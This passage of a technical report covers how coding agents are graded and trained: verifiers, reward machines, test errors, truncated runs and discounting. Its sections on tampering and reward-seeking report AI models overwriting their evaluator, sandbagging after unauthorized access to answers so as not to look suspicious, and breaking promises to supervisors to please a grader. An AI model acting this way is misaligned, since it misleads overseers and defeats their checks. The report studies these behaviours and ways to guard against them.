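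Cui and colleagues therefore give a verifier agent both sources. It first looks at the last screenshot and a summary of the actions. If these are not enough, it looks at earlier screenshots, and after that it may run commands on the machine. The summary leaves out the first agent's plans and analysis, which might contain mistakes. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the model completed 55.9% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks, and succeeded as a verifier 83.1% of the time. Cui and colleagues take this as evidence that checking a task is easier than doing it. The comparison somewhat overstates the verifier's advantage, because a verifier can often guess pass or fail correctly, while an agent can almost never complete a desktop task by guessing.

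Transcripts alone give a noisier grade. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs of transcripts from the same command-line task, one from a successful run and one from a failed run. The model scored the successful run higher 73.1% of the time with its coarsest scoring and 78.3% when it combined three separate criteria, compared with 50% by chance. Transcripts do contain some evidence that the final files lack. In one pair, both agents made a slow database query faster, but only one had checked the new query's output against the original's.

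### Rewards that depend on the past

A reward that depends on more than the current step is called non-Markovian. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) defines it as a function

r : (S × A)* → ℝ

where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, and the star means a sequence of any finite length. The function takes everything that has happened so far and returns a number.

Often only a little of the past matters. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, use the example of a robot that must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. When the robot enters the office, its position does not show whether it is carrying coffee. A reward machine keeps track of this. It is a finite-state machine with

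- a finite set U of internal states, with a starting state u_0, and a set F of final states;
- a rule δ_u that moves the machine to a new internal state when certain events occur;
- a rule δ_r that sets the reward for each internal state.

In the example, the machine stays in u_0 until the robot picks up the coffee, when the machine moves to u_1. From u_1, reaching the office gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode without a reward. The reward is non-Markovian in S but Markovian in pairs (s, u), so ordinary learning algorithms work once the agent uses the pair as its state.

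The same device handles a rule about how an agent repairs a program. Suppose the computer in the bug example also holds a file with the correct answer, and a repair should count only if the agent never opened it. The final code may be identical whether or not the agent opened the file, since opening a file need not change it. A machine with two working states is enough. It starts in "not opened", moves permanently to "opened" if the agent opens the file, and gives a reward of 1 at submission only if it is still in "not opened" and the patch is correct.

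Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a reward machine can distinguish only those histories that a finite set of regular expressions can tell apart. It therefore cannot count without limit, though a cap on the number of turns would make any count finite. In practice, something must also detect the events. If the environment does not record which files the agent opens, nobody can run the two-state machine above.

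### One history, two grades

The history s_t is a sufficient basis for the agent's decisions, but it does not always determine the grade. In the bug example, an agent that patches A without inspecting produces the same transcript under both causes, but the grade is 1 if the cause is A and 0 if it is B.

What the history does determine is the expected grade. It is the average of the reward over the hidden states that are compatible with the history:

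E[r_{T-1} | s_T] = Σ P(z_{T-1}, z_T | s_T) · ℛ(z_{T-1}, a_{T-1}, z_T)

This is 0.6 for the blind patch. For an agent that inspected and then patched the reported cause, it equals the probability the agent assigns to that cause.

The verifier in this example is perfectly accurate. Its grades vary between identical transcripts because it has access to the program and the agent does not. If a verifier limited to the transcript passes the blind-patch transcript with probability q, its verdict is correct with probability 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is never above 0.6. A more intelligent judge would do no better, because the transcript lacks the necessary information.

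If the verifier grades only the transcript, by a fixed rule, the history determines the grade. But the agent wrote much of that transcript, so it can raise its grade by writing a convincing account of its work as well as by making a good repair.

### Wrong passes and wrong failures

So far we have assumed that the verifier makes no mistakes, but real verifiers make two kinds. A false pass gives a reward of 1 to a failed attempt, and a false fail gives 0 to a successful one.

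Some false fails come from flaky tests, which can give different results on the same code because the sources of chance in W, such as process scheduling, affect tests too. Even rare failures add up when a patch has to pass every test. If each of 52 tests failed at random once in a thousand runs, a correct patch would fail about 5% of the time. With one failure in a hundred runs, it would fail about 41% of the time. An ordinary reward machine cannot represent a grade that varies by chance, since its rewards are fixed numbers. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) replaces those numbers with probability distributions.

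Other false fails come from tests that require something the issue text doesn't mention, such as a particular error message. According to *RoboBugBench* (2026), 93 annotators examined 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for the Verified selection and flagged 61.1% for unfair tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training collection, under a stricter rule. It counts a test as unfair only if the test rejects a concrete alternative fix, although language models still judge whether that fix is reasonable. The usual repair is to add the missing requirement to the task description and leave the tests unchanged. Of 588 attempted repairs, 184 passed a check for leaked solutions and a second audit.

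Weak tests cause false passes. The published rates vary widely, partly because they measure different things:

- In a manual analysis of 251 patches from one early agent, which *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites, 12.75% were incorrect and still passed. A later study of three systems found that 7.8% of passing patches were wrong.
- *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) confirms 324 wrong fixes among 5,016 rewarded runs in SWE-smith, a set of training data. That is about 6.5%, with language models as the judges.
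- An attacker model that was trying to get wrong patches accepted succeeded on 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, in an audit that Gupta and Joshi summarise.

The first two figures are shares of patches that agents wrote while trying to solve the task, while the last is the share of tasks with a weakness that someone can find by looking for it. Early in training, agents mostly try to solve the task, but they may drift toward finding and exploiting such weaknesses because training rewards any patch that passes the verifier.

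### How errors change the expected reward

Let FP be the probability that the verifier passes a failed attempt, FN the probability that it fails a successful one, and p the policy's true success rate. If the errors depend on nothing else, the expected grade is

p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP = FP + J·p, where J = 1 − FP − FN

The false-pass rate raises every policy's expected grade by the same amount, and J (one minus the false-pass and false-fail rates) scales down the differences between policies. On one set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker had no false passes and 10.4% false fails, so J was about 0.90. A language model checking the same kind of answers had 33.6% false passes and 16.2% false fails, so J was about 0.50.

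The table applies three faulty verifiers to the bug example, with a fully reliable *inspect*.

| Policy | True success rate | Expected grade, FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.05 | Expected grade, FP = 0.7 and FN = 0.4 | Expected grade if *patch A* always passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *patch B*, *submit* | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.4 |
| *patch A*, *submit* | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 1 |
| *inspect*, patch the cause found, *submit* | 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1 |

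With the first verifier, J is 0.85 and inspection still gives a clearly higher return. With the second, J is −0.1, so the order of the policies reverses and training would favor the worst of them. The third verifier is accurate except that its tests pass *patch A* whatever the cause. Inspection then uses a turn without improving the grade, so if γ is below 1, the blind patch has the higher return and training would teach the agent to stop inspecting. The formula with J does not cover this case, because the error depends on which patch the agent submits.

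Experiments support the distinction between random errors and errors that an agent can learn to trigger. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, which makes J only 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, however, collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards. In another experiment, the verifier passed any answer containing the word "python". The policy learned to include the word, and its true accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

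Studies disagree about whether more training can make up for random errors. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that when J is positive, errors mostly slow learning and leave the end point roughly unchanged. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests this with two small Qwen models on school mathematics and finds that the gap in accuracy persists even with many more attempts per question. Gupta and Joshi point out that the theoretical result assumes no penalty for moving away from the original model. With such a penalty, theory also predicts a lower end point.

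The weak tests that come with real benchmarks fall between random noise and a planted trigger, because they accept the same wrong program every time but nobody designed them to be easy to exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming tasks, once with the roughly three original tests per task and once with about a hundred generated ones. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, and about half of the false passes were actually wrong code. On new tasks, however, the two trained models differed by only 0.2 points.

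The share of false passes was already at its long-run level in the first steps of training and did not grow. Zhang concludes that training was selecting mistakes the model already made, and found no sign that the model was learning to exploit the tests. However, the models were small, training lasted 400 steps, and each task required a single answer. Gupta and Joshi searched the literature up to September 2026 and found no study that measured how verifier errors affect the training of agents on long tasks.

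### What the final grade leaves open

A verifier that checks only the final state gives the same reward to every path that ends in that state. An agent can delete a directory and restore it, read files it had no reason to open, or misreport what it did without changing its reward, so the reward doesn't favor an honest route to a good outcome over a dishonest one.

The most direct abuse is to tamper with the verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the policy could overwrite the program that evaluated it. By the end, a small Phi-4 model was cheating in 99.9% of its attempts, and only 1.2% of its solutions were correct. In a second experiment, only two of the eight models that could overwrite the test program learned to do so.

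A modest grade can also be misleading. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an incident from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model. The model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied how to distinguish a model that tries to do what its developers want from one that tries to please the grader. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced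 the same task, which they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers put the preferences in training documents because a model that reads them in its prompt may suspect a test.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which did not include safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the influence of the grader's preferences tended to grow during training, while the results of comparisons between other authorities changed little.

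In a separate experiment with gpt-oss-120b, an open model, the average shift toward the grader's preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after training that taught the model to cheat on tests. The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. But a general decline in honesty does not easily explain the difference within that run, because the later version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed honesty would be rewarded.

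### Guards

One safeguard is to compute the grade from records the agent cannot alter. The environment can keep its own log of commands and changed files, and run a clean copy of the tests after submission. The log also makes the agent's path part of the state, so the verifier can check rules about the agent's conduct using only the final state z_T.

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle to programs with a formal specification. The agent writes the code and a proof, and a proof checker determines whether the program meets the specification for every possible input. This removes the problem of weak tests, but an agent can still cheat by weakening the specification or by inserting an assumption that the checker accepts without proof. The environment therefore recovers the specification from the submission, compares it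 with the original, and looks for unproved assumptions.

The scores are set so that cheating is worse than failing. A complete, honest proof scores between 2 and 3, and a partial one between 0 and 1. A proof that succeeds only because the agent changed the specification scores between −1 and 0, and one that assumes what it should prove scores −2 or less. An agent that never submits gets −1.5. A model trained with these scores solved 93.5% of unseen code-generation tasks, compared with 71.0% for a pass-or-fail reward. This result is stronger evidence about the effect of partial credit than about the effect of the guards against cheating.

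Adding tests can also strengthen a test suite. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* supplies a verified extra test for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes it found. For the other 34, the auditors wrote no test that met their conditions. But new tests can introduce errors. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected even the developers' correct patch. Checks after every turn would catch some misconduct earlier but would require more resources.

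### What one label per episode can teach

Theorists have asked how much an agent can learn from one number per episode. They usually measure progress by regret, the total shortfall in reward relative to the best policy over N episodes. If regret grows in proportion to √N, the average shortfall per episode shrinks as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

Efroni and colleagues treat the case in which the number is a sum of step rewards. They assume that the agent sees the state, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the average reward for an action depends only on the state and the action. The learner can then recover the step rewards by least squares, the method used to fit a line to data. Suppose that one episode contains step x once and step y once and totals 3, while another contains x once and y twice and totals 5. Then y is worth 2 and x is worth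 1. With random variation, the learner needs more episodes and finds the values that fit best. If the agent must also learn how the environment responds, one of their algorithms has regret of order

|S|² · |A|^{3/2} · T^{3/2} · √N

up to logarithmic factors, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

This result covers a terminal reward, which is a sum with only one non-zero term, but it assumes that the agent sees the state. In a partially observable task, histories have to serve as states, and their number grows exponentially with the number of turns. With ten possible combinations of action and observation per turn, there are 10³⁰ histories after 30 turns, so a bound that contains |S|² gives no useful guarantee.

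Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, drop the assumption that the label is a sum. Their label is binary, and its probability follows a logistic model:

P(label = 1 | τ) = μ(w · φ(τ)), with μ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here τ is the whole trajectory of states and actions, φ(τ) is a list of d numerical features that describe it, and w is an unknown list of weights. The agent knows φ and sees the states, which are again finite in number. The features and weights have known size limits. Under these assumptions, Chatterji and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret grows as √N. The bound also contains a factor that grows with the permitted size of the weights, because labels that are almost certain to be 0 or 1 give little information about w.

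The best policy in this model may depend on past steps even though the agent sees the current state. Suppose the weighted features so far add up to −3, and the agent can take a safe step worth 1 or a gamble worth 3 or −1 with equal probability. The safe step gives a success probability of 12% and the gamble 26%. If the total so far is +3, the safe step gives 98% and the gamble 94%. The right choice depends on the running total, which the current state may not include. This also makes planning hard. Chatterji and colleagues obtain an efficient algorithm only by also assuming that the features are sums over steps and that the agent can explore every direction in the feature space. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to grades with several levels, for environments whose transition probabilities the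 agent already knows.

Later work replaces the finite list of states with general classes of functions, which is closer to how neural networks learn. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an agent can come within ε of the best policy after a number of episodes proportional to T³/ε² multiplied by terms for the complexity of the environment and the function classes. But they construct a two-step problem in which learning from the outcome takes a number of episodes exponential in d, the number of reward features. With a reward at each step, about d²/ε² episodes are enough.

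*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) finds a similar difference for learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes. If the label is a sum of step rewards, the number of episodes needed grows as T⁴/ε². If the label is 1 only when every step succeeds, a learner may need on the order of 2^T episodes, even when the environment is deterministic and the records cover each individual step well.

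A combination lock with T steps shows why. Each step offers two options, one of them right, and the lock opens only if every choice is right. A failed attempt gives almost no information about which choices were wrong. With 30 steps, random choices open the lock about once in a billion attempts. This is a worst case for a learner that starts with no knowledge of the task. A language model that is right 80% of the time at each step would succeed in 0.1% of attempts, as calculated earlier, which is often enough for it to learn from a terminal reward.

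## Complete trajectories and runs cut short

A terminal reward requires a terminal state, and many runs never reach one. An agent may use up its turns while it is still testing a repair, or the machine it works on may fail. The developers then have to decide whether to count the run as a failure, count it as a partial success or exclude it from the data.

### How a run ends

A trajectory is complete once it reaches a terminal state, whether or not the agent succeeded. An agent that submits an empty patch on its first turn has a complete trajectory with a reward of 0. If an agent has repaired the bug but is still testing, its trajectory is incomplete.

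Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, trained a coding agent with 32 billion parameters and recorded why each run stopped. There were three kinds of reason:

- the agent chose to stop, by submitting a patch;
- the run reached a limit of 150 turns, 5,400 seconds or 108,000 tokens of context;
- the infrastructure failed, for example because the container (the isolated environment in which the agent's commands run) did not start.

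Software for training agents often reports termination and truncation separately. In the toolkit presented in *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), the environment returns separate "terminated" and "truncated" flags after every step.

Faults are harder to classify when the agent causes them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes agents that deleted essential system files or the whole file system during training. DeepSeek counts such a crash as a failed run. This fits the POMDP because the deletion was an action and the broken machine is the resulting state. If a container never starts, no action caused the failure, so a reward of 0 would only add noise.

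Some cases fall in between. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searched the text of every file from the root directory down. The search read a special system file and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent's command caused the crash, but trying a text search was reasonable. Because containers on one machine share a kernel, such a crash can also end the runs of other agents that did not cause it.

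### The limit as part of the task

A time limit can end an episode or only interrupt it, depending on what the limit is for. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tasks with a real deadline from tasks without one, where trainers use a limit only to restart often and collect varied experience.

If the deadline is part of the task, the environment should treat reaching it as a transition to a terminal state, and the agent's input needs to include the time left. In one of Pardo and colleagues' examples, an agent in state A can stay, for a reward of 0, or jump to state B, for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and every later step there gives a reward of −1. The best plan is to stay in A until the last step and then jump. An agent that has no information about the time and always takes the same action in A can do no better than stay there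 and earn 0.

In another example, a driver in a queue of cars must reach an exit before time runs out. At each step, staying in the queue moves the car forward one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward one place with probability 0.8 but causes a crash with probability 0.1. Suppose the exit is one place away. With one step left, the driver should overtake. With two steps left, staying first and overtaking only if necessary succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, while overtaking first succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. The best action therefore depends on the time left as well as the car's position.

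The same thing happens in the example of the bug with two possible causes. The agent should inspect first if it has three turns left, but with two it has no time to inspect and should patch A and submit.

An agent that keeps its whole history can count its turns, and if the limit never changes, it can learn the limit from experience. But it usually can't see a time limit, and it may lose count if it works from summaries of that history. Song and colleagues therefore add a line to the environment's response after every turn, giving the current step, the maximum and the steps remaining.

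If the deadline is not real, Pardo and colleagues recommend estimating what the agent would have gone on to earn. Suppose that a limit stops a run at step N, before any reward. The estimated return for an earlier step t is then

γ^(N−t) V(s_N)

where V(s_N) is the predicted return from the history at which the run stopped. Treating the cutoff as a failure would put 0 in its place. With this correction, a simulated one-legged robot that trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million. The correction requires a critic to predict V. Many language-model agents train without one, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each run's reward with the mean of several runs at the same task.

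Limits on coding agents keep training affordable, but agents also work under limits after training. When Song and colleagues raised the limit in tests from 25 turns to 150, their agent solved many more tasks, though it gained little beyond about 125 turns. A benchmark score therefore depends on both the agent and its limit. Developers also use limits to shape behavior. Liu, Sims and colleagues note that earlier projects using GRPO tuned the maximum number of turns to make agents efficient.

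### Six treatments of a truncated run

| Treatment | What training receives | Objective it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Grade it 0 | A failure | Submitting a correct result within the limit |
| Grade the work so far | The verifier's grade for the files at the cutoff | Having correct files at the deadline, submitted or not |
| Force a submission at a reduced reward | The same grade times a factor such as 0.5 | Correct files at the deadline, with a preference for stopping in time |
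| Mask it | Nothing | A high success rate among the runs that finish |
| Resume it | The grade when the run eventually ends | Success without the limit |
| Rerun it | The grade of the first attempt that finishes | Success when retries are cheap |

Suppose an agent can make long or short attempts at a task. Long attempts finish within the limit half the time, and those that finish succeed 80% of the time. Short attempts always finish and succeed 50% of the time. A quarter of the unfinished long attempts have already solved the task when they reach the limit.

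| Treatment | Average reward, long attempts | Average reward, short attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Grade truncated runs 0 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Grade the work so far | 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Force a submission at half reward | 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 ≈ 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Mask truncated runs | 0.80 | 0.50 |

If the user needs a submitted answer by the deadline, an unfinished attempt is worthless, and short attempts really are better. Rerunning long attempts until one finishes gives a success rate of 0.8 but takes two attempts on average. This suits a user who cares more about the quality of the answer than about the extra attempts. Resuming the unfinished attempts would also give 0.8 if they went on to succeed as often as the finished ones. They probably wouldn't, since hard tasks tend to take longer. Song and colleagues found in four datasets that the success rate fell steadily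 as the number of turns rose.

Masking truncated runs changes what the agent learns, even though it only leaves data out. Suppose the agent makes long and short attempts equally often, half of the long attempts are truncated, and finished attempts earn an average reward of 0.8 if long and 0.5 if short. Suppose also that training compares each reward with the average, which is 0.6 among the finished runs. A long attempt then receives 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = +0.1 on average, counting the masked ones as no update, and a short attempt receives 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so training shifts the agent toward long attempts. If truncated runs count as 0 instead, the overall average is 0.45, the two figures become −0.05 and +0.05, and training shifts the agent toward short attempts.

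In general, comparing finished runs only with each other trains the agent to raise P(success | finished). The agent can do this by solving more tasks, but also by letting doubtful attempts run until they reach the limit, which excludes them from the data.

The treatment can also change the best plan for a single task. In the bug example with a limit of two turns, an agent that inspects and then applies the right patch has correct files but no turn left to submit. It receives 0 under the first treatment, 1 if the verifier grades the work so far, and 0.5 under forced submission at half reward. Patching A without inspecting first and then submitting gives 0.6 in all three cases. The agent should therefore inspect only if unsubmitted work earns the full reward.

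### Reruns, forced submissions and masking in practice

When testing their agents, Zainullina and colleagues by default graded whatever changes an agent had made before it ran out of context. A fine-tuned Qwen model solved 16.2% of 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified under this rule. The rate rose to 22.8% when they restarted the agent from the beginning until it submitted, with at most ten extra attempts. A user could do the same, because the decision to restart does not depend on the tests.

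The gain came from discarding runs that would probably have failed anyway, since the agent had often made an unrecoverable mistake before it ran out of context. GPT-4o stayed at 22.0% under the same rule, which suggests that it nearly always submitted.

Song and colleagues at first gave truncated runs a reward of 0. Early in training, about 20% of runs reached a limit, often because the agent kept writing tests and revising its code without submitting. The researchers later tested the code from these runs and found that 24.3% of them had already solved the problem. About 5% of all runs were therefore correct repairs that received a reward of 0. The average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed.

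They then had the verifier grade the code at the cutoff and gave half the usual reward for a pass. Training became stable, and the success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 57.8% before reinforcement learning to 61.4% after it. Even with the half reward, the trained agent most often used between 120 and 140 of its 150 turns in tests, while before reinforcement learning it tended to submit earlier.

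Masking also led to collapse in this project, although the developers of DeepSWE, an earlier coding agent, had recommended it for stability. Song and colleagues suggest that the results differed because DeepSWE had no preliminary training on example runs and used simpler tasks, while their own agent had already learned from long, varied examples. This explanation is uncertain because the two projects differ in several ways.

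Studies of single-answer reasoning also give mixed results. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques, explains why masking can help. A token limit can cut off sound reasoning just before the answer, and a grade of 0 then labels that reasoning as wrong. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compares masking with a penalty at different stages of training, and finds that masking helped when the limit was 8,000 tokens but hurt when it was 32,000. This is probably because a tight limit interrupts many good answers, while most answers that exceed a loose limit were not making progress.

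Masking can also remove too much data. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which many attempts were long for good reasons and regularly reached the limit, so masking them discarded most of the data. The few attempts left for each task tended to have the same reward, so comparing them gave no training signal, and the model stopped improving without any error message. Raising the limit solved the problem by letting good long attempts finish.

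### Attempts that never took place

A reward can also be missing because the attempt never took place. In *FC-SWE*, Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent to recover from failure. The agent makes eight independent attempts at each task. After each failure, the training program restores the repository to its original state and gives the agent one more attempt, with the failed patch and the test output in its prompt. If an initial attempt succeeds, it has no follow-up attempt and therefore no second reward.

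Each pair of attempts has one of three reward sequences: [1, ⊥], [0, 1] or [0, 0]. ⊥ marks an attempt that never took place, and training leaves it out of both the average and the update. If all eight first attempts succeed, for example, the average reward is 1 and no attempt scores above it. Counting the eight unused second attempts as failures would lower the average to 0.5, and training would then reinforce all eight successes.

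Liufu and colleagues also assign each reward only to the attempt that earned it. A successful second attempt does not make the first one a success, because the first patch was still wrong.

A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt and 52.8% within two attempts after FC-SWE training, compared with 38.9% and 48.5% after ordinary GRPO. On the second attempt, the model had access to the output of a failed verification, so the two-attempt figures are not comparable with normal benchmark scores. FC-SWE also ran extra attempts during training, so some of its advantage may come from the additional data.

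### Saving and copying an unfinished run

A trainer needs the environment state z_t as well as the history s_t to resume a run or try several continuations of it. The history is text and easy to save. The state includes edited files, installed packages and running processes.

Zainullina and colleagues call an environment non-serializable if its state cannot be saved and restored at an arbitrary step, and if each action changes the state in place, perhaps irreversibly. In such an environment, nobody can undo an action, copy the state or start two continuations from it. This rules out methods such as Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly returns to earlier states to try other actions.

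Their main example, in 2025, was a coding agent in a Docker container. The tool CRIU can save a container's processes, but it could not reliably preserve shared memory or connections between processes. Rerunning all the earlier commands in a fresh container is slow, since they may include long compilations, and it can produce a different state because of chance events.

When the verifier runs only at the end, a non-serializable environment provides graded data only for full runs from the start. To estimate how promising the situation was at turn 40, a trainer would ideally run ten continuations from that point and count the successes, but in this environment the trainer has only the continuation that actually happened.

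By late 2026, several systems could save or copy the state of a coding environment. They differ in how much they save:

- Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPROUT*, save the changes to the disk after every turn, together with the agent's context. This is enough because they forbid background processes, so everything that lasts from one turn to the next is on the disk.
- *DeltaBox* (2026) also saves processes. It can return to an earlier point within milliseconds or start several copies from any point in a run.
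- *BunshinRL* (2026) copies live containers, using a modified Linux kernel and a modified version of CRIU.
- *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) copies processes, memory, files and network state without changes to the kernel.

The environments use a lot of memory. *BunshinRL* notes that 256 runs need 1 TB at 4 GB per environment. The newer systems reduce memory use by letting copies share whatever has not changed.

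Simple replay has also become more useful. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeats, in a second environment, only the actions that changed the repository, and tests the code there while the agent continues working. This added about two seconds to each run. It reproduces the files but not the rest of the machine's state.

SPROUT uses saved states in training. For each task, the agent makes two attempts from the start, and the training program then continues each attempt three times from an intermediate turn. If both original attempts failed, the same model reads the test results, chooses where to resume and writes the first new action. Training on these runs raised a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 62.7% to 84.3% on a hard set from SWE-bench Pro and from 49.4% to 64.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Ordinary GRPO raised the first score to 74.5% but lowered the second to 39.3%.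 SPROUT also shortened each training step from 3.77 hours to 2.28 hours.

The ability to go back is only part of the explanation. In a separate test without training, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 85.8% of a set of long coding tasks with the full method. When it resumed from the selected turn without a suggested first action, it solved 49.6%, below the 68.1% it solved with four independent attempts. A continuation keeps the failed run's mistakes as well as its progress, and the agent may need to know which tests failed to find those mistakes. That information is available during training but usually not afterwards.

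Some environments still can't be saved and restored. Loading a copy of a container doesn't recall an email the agent has sent or undo its changes to someone else's database. For agents that act on such systems, full runs from the start remain the only graded data, unless the developers build a simulated version.

### Why short runs are over-represented

Asynchronous training may leave too many short runs in the training data, even if every run eventually finishes. Some machines continuously add finished runs to a shared buffer while others take runs from it to update the model, so updates don't have to wait for the slowest run (*APRIL*, 2025).

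Suppose 100 runs start together, half taking 10 minutes and half taking 60, and a new run replaces each one that finishes. The first 50 short runs finish after 10 minutes, about 25 more after 20, and so on. Before the first long run finishes, the buffer has received about 97 short ones. If the trainer uses runs in order of arrival, its first updates use only short runs.

A buffer full of short runs also distorts the rewards, because failed runs are often longer than successful ones. In *AsyncWebRL* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, failed runs averaged 12.5 steps at the start of training and successful ones 5.1. *Libra* (2026) similarly finds that failures concentrate among the longest runs with the most tool calls. The buffer therefore overstates the agent's success rate, and the agent may learn to associate short runs with success even where length makes no difference.

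The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a remedy in which the system generates several times as many runs as one update needs before the first update, so that long runs have time to finish. It then sorts the runs by length, divides them into groups and takes one run from each group for every update. It takes the oldest run in each group first, because it discards runs from model versions that are too far out of date.

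Interruptions cause a similar bias, but it persists after the start. Suppose each turn has a 1% chance of being interrupted by a hardware fault or a more urgent job. A 10-turn run finishes without interruption about 90% of the time, and a 100-turn run about 37%. If the agent is equally likely to produce either length, and the system restarts every interrupted run from the beginning, about 71% of the finished runs will be short. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls restarting from scratch "mathematically incorrect" for this reason. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that does restart interrupted runs from the original prompt. The size of the bias depends on how often interruptions happen.

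DeepSeek records every token as the model produces it, so that an interrupted output can continue from where it stopped. For agents, the state of the environment must also be preserved. DeepSeek at first kept a log of commands and their results. After an interruption, the system read the recorded results instead of running the commands again, since running a command twice can have different effects from running it once. According to Huang and colleagues, the company now runs the agent's control program and its environment on separate machines from the training job. When the training job stops, the system pauses the environments, frees most of their memory and later resumes each run from the same state.

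## Return-to-go and the discount factor

A discount factor γ below 1 makes the return-to-go of a successful run smaller for early steps than for late ones. As a result, the choice of γ can determine whether a trained agent investigates a problem or guesses.

### Derivation and values

Separating the first term of the general return, the discounted sum of all rewards from step t onward, gives a recursion, with R_T = 0 because no reward follows the last action:

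R_t = r_t + γ R_{t+1}

With a sparse terminal reward, the recursion starts from R_{T-1} = r_{T-1}, and for every earlier step r_t is zero, so R_t = γ R_{t+1}. Each step back from the end multiplies the grade by γ once. Step t lies T−t−1 steps before the last action, so

R_t = γ^(T−t−1) r_{T-1}

The table gives the values for a successful episode of 20 turns.

| Action | Actions still to come | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 |
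|---|---|---|---|---|
| a_0 | 19 | 1 | 0.826 | 0.377 |
| a_5 | 14 | 1 | 0.869 | 0.488 |
| a_10 | 9 | 1 | 0.914 | 0.630 |
| a_15 | 4 | 1 | 0.961 | 0.815 |
| a_18 | 1 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.950 |
| a_19 (submission) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

By a common rule of thumb, a discount factor of γ corresponds to a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 20 steps for γ = 0.95 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Discounting reduces the value of a reward that many steps away by a little under two thirds.

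The exponent of γ is measured in turns. If it were measured in tokens, even γ = 0.99 would reduce a reward 1,000 tokens away to about 0.00004 of its value. Liu and colleagues note that projects treating each token as an action have tended to succeed with γ = 1.

### Other ways of counting

Published formulas for this quantity look different because papers number the steps differently. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) writes R_{t+1} for the reward that follows action A_t. The final reward is then R_T, but the exponent of γ is still T−t−1. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) numbers the turns from 1 to T and writes γ^(T−t). Both versions leave the last action undiscounted, so they give the same values as the table.

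In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026), the reward has index T and the return from the start is γ^T times the grade. This return has one more factor of γ than the one in this report, but the extra factor is the same for every episode, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

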